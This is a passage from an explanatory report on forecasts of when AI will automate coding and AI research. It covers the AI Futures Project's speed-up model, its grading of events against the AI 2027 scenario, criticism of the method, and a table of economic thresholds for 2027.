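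The simplest version of the speed-up method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, the Automated Coder requires a speed-up of U, and the doubling time is d months, then

months to the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply that the Automated Coder will arrive in May 2028, after 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months.

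Today's speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 would give a date of May 2029, and 4 would give autumn 2027.

The three methods in the full model gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But each method only estimates how capable AI must be, and the same model then forecasts when AI will reach that level, so an error in that model would affect all three dates. The same forecasters chose the parameters for every method. They tried to do this before looking at the results, but AI Futures Project notes that Lifland saw the simple speed-up model's results before setting his own estimates for it.

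### Grading reality against *AI 2027*

The group also compares real events with its scenario and adjusts its forecasts accordingly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a path on which AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent during that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its median forecasts were somewhat later, so it already thought events would probably happen more slowly than in the scenario.

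In February 2026 the group estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The revenue and investment predictions had done better than most. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario's leading company reached in June 2025. Compute growth was mostly on pace, but the group thought no leading developer had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

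By spring, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it. The forecasters noted, in reply to an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, that Anthropic and OpenAI were trading at a little over $1 trillion in private markets, about what the scenario had predicted for April. The scenario also has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had reached $81 billion by the end of October.

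In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may have come from dropping some older predictions, including benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been far too optimistic. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding test would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%.

The scenario put full coding automation about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, automation takes 21 ÷ 0.75, or 28 months, and arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months and arrives in early 2028.

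The forecasters' own medians for the Automated Coder also moved closer during the year.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Halstead's August median was January 2029. The three were working from much the same evidence, so a gap of more than two years shows how much still depends on judgement. Lifland's range was also very wide, with a 10% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after October 2070.

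METR's report then changed their forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of reaching this point before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

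Less than a year earlier, the group had moved its forecast in the other direction. Its December 2025 AI Futures Project model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's findings suggest that they overcorrected.

A result this surprising may reflect an error in the measurement as well as in the model. Suppose METR would report such a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A 4% prior that the speed-up is real would then rise to 25%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's 1.7-fold estimate, their model gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This method treats the estimate as correct. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave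 dates in the second half of 2027.

None of those simpler extrapolations uses revenue. Economic data matter even less to the group's forecasts of takeoff speed. Those forecasts depend most on how quickly AI acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments), which no economic series measures. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that replacing Kokotajlo's research taste estimate with his own lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

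### Criticism of the method

The article in Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction in *AI 2027* had done worst. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and in February the group's score for this was only 17%. The forecasters replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which shifted the whole line down, but that it was rising about as steeply as they had expected. The reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the score depends on a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

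One reader raised a more basic objection to *AI 2027*, in which AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027 and then suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Good predictions about the steady period are weak evidence for the sudden change, because people who expect a gradual takeoff could have made many of the same ones. Lifland accepts that there may be no obvious, conclusive evidence, but expects careful observers to find some evidence that separates the two views before the sudden change.

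The Automated Coder milestone is also hard to recognise. No company will have to choose between all its programmers and all its AI, so people could disagree for years about whether AI has reached it. A reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, since those figures would at least appear in its accounts.

Readers of the AI Futures Project blog trusted the revenue method least. One pointed to circular financing, which can raise revenue without better models. Another thought competition could hold revenue down no matter how capable the models became.

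### Thresholds for 2027

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt set dated tests in advance for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He shortened the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length and worked out what should happen along the way. For example, AI should have made research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. He also said the forecast would be clearly wrong if AI obviously could not automate AI research and most remote white-collar work by July 2027.

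Writing predictions down can also reveal errors that hindsight would hide. Cotra found that the forecasts she had registered for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of the usual complaint about AI forecasts. Other forecasters in the same survey also underestimated revenue, by a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

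The thresholds below are illustrative. The two developers' combined run rate would reach about $470 billion at the end of 2027 if it keeps tripling each year, or about $210 billion if it grows 1.5-fold each year. Capex of $1.1 trillion would be 50% more than in 2026 and somewhat more than analysts expect. The productivity thresholds are about two standard errors above and below the latest year's 2.1%. Under the simple interest-rate formula, a two-percentage-point rise in real yields corresponds to about a 25% chance of explosive growth within ten years.

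Anyone using the table should also write down how likely each result is under each scenario. If revenue above $450 billion has a 40% chance under broad automation and a 20% chance under slow institutional change, that result doubles the odds of broad automation relative to slow institutional change. Choosing which release of the productivity figures to use also helps, because the first release for the end of 2027 will not appear until early 2028 and later releases will revise it.

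| Measure | High result | Middle result | Low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, end of 2027 | Over $450 billion: broad automation | $200–450 billion: slow institutional change, but only slightly | Under $200 billion: a bust if compute gets cheap and chips sit idle, or a software loop if compute stays expensive and developers keep more of it for research |
| Four hyperscalers' capex, all of 2027 | Over $1.1 trillion: broad automation, slightly | $730 billion to $1.1 trillion: no clear favourite | Under $730 billion: a bust, unless shortages of chips or power caused the fall |
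| US labour productivity growth, fourth quarter of 2026 to fourth quarter of 2027 | Over 4%: broad automation, if many industries share the gain | 0–4%: a software loop or slow institutional change, slightly | Below 0%: a bust, if investment also falls |
| Ten-year real US Treasury yield, change from December 2026 to December 2027 | Up 2 points or more: broad automation or a software loop, if yields also rise in other countries | Between a 1-point fall and a 2-point rise: no clear favourite | Down 1 point or more: a bust, if AI borrowing also falls |
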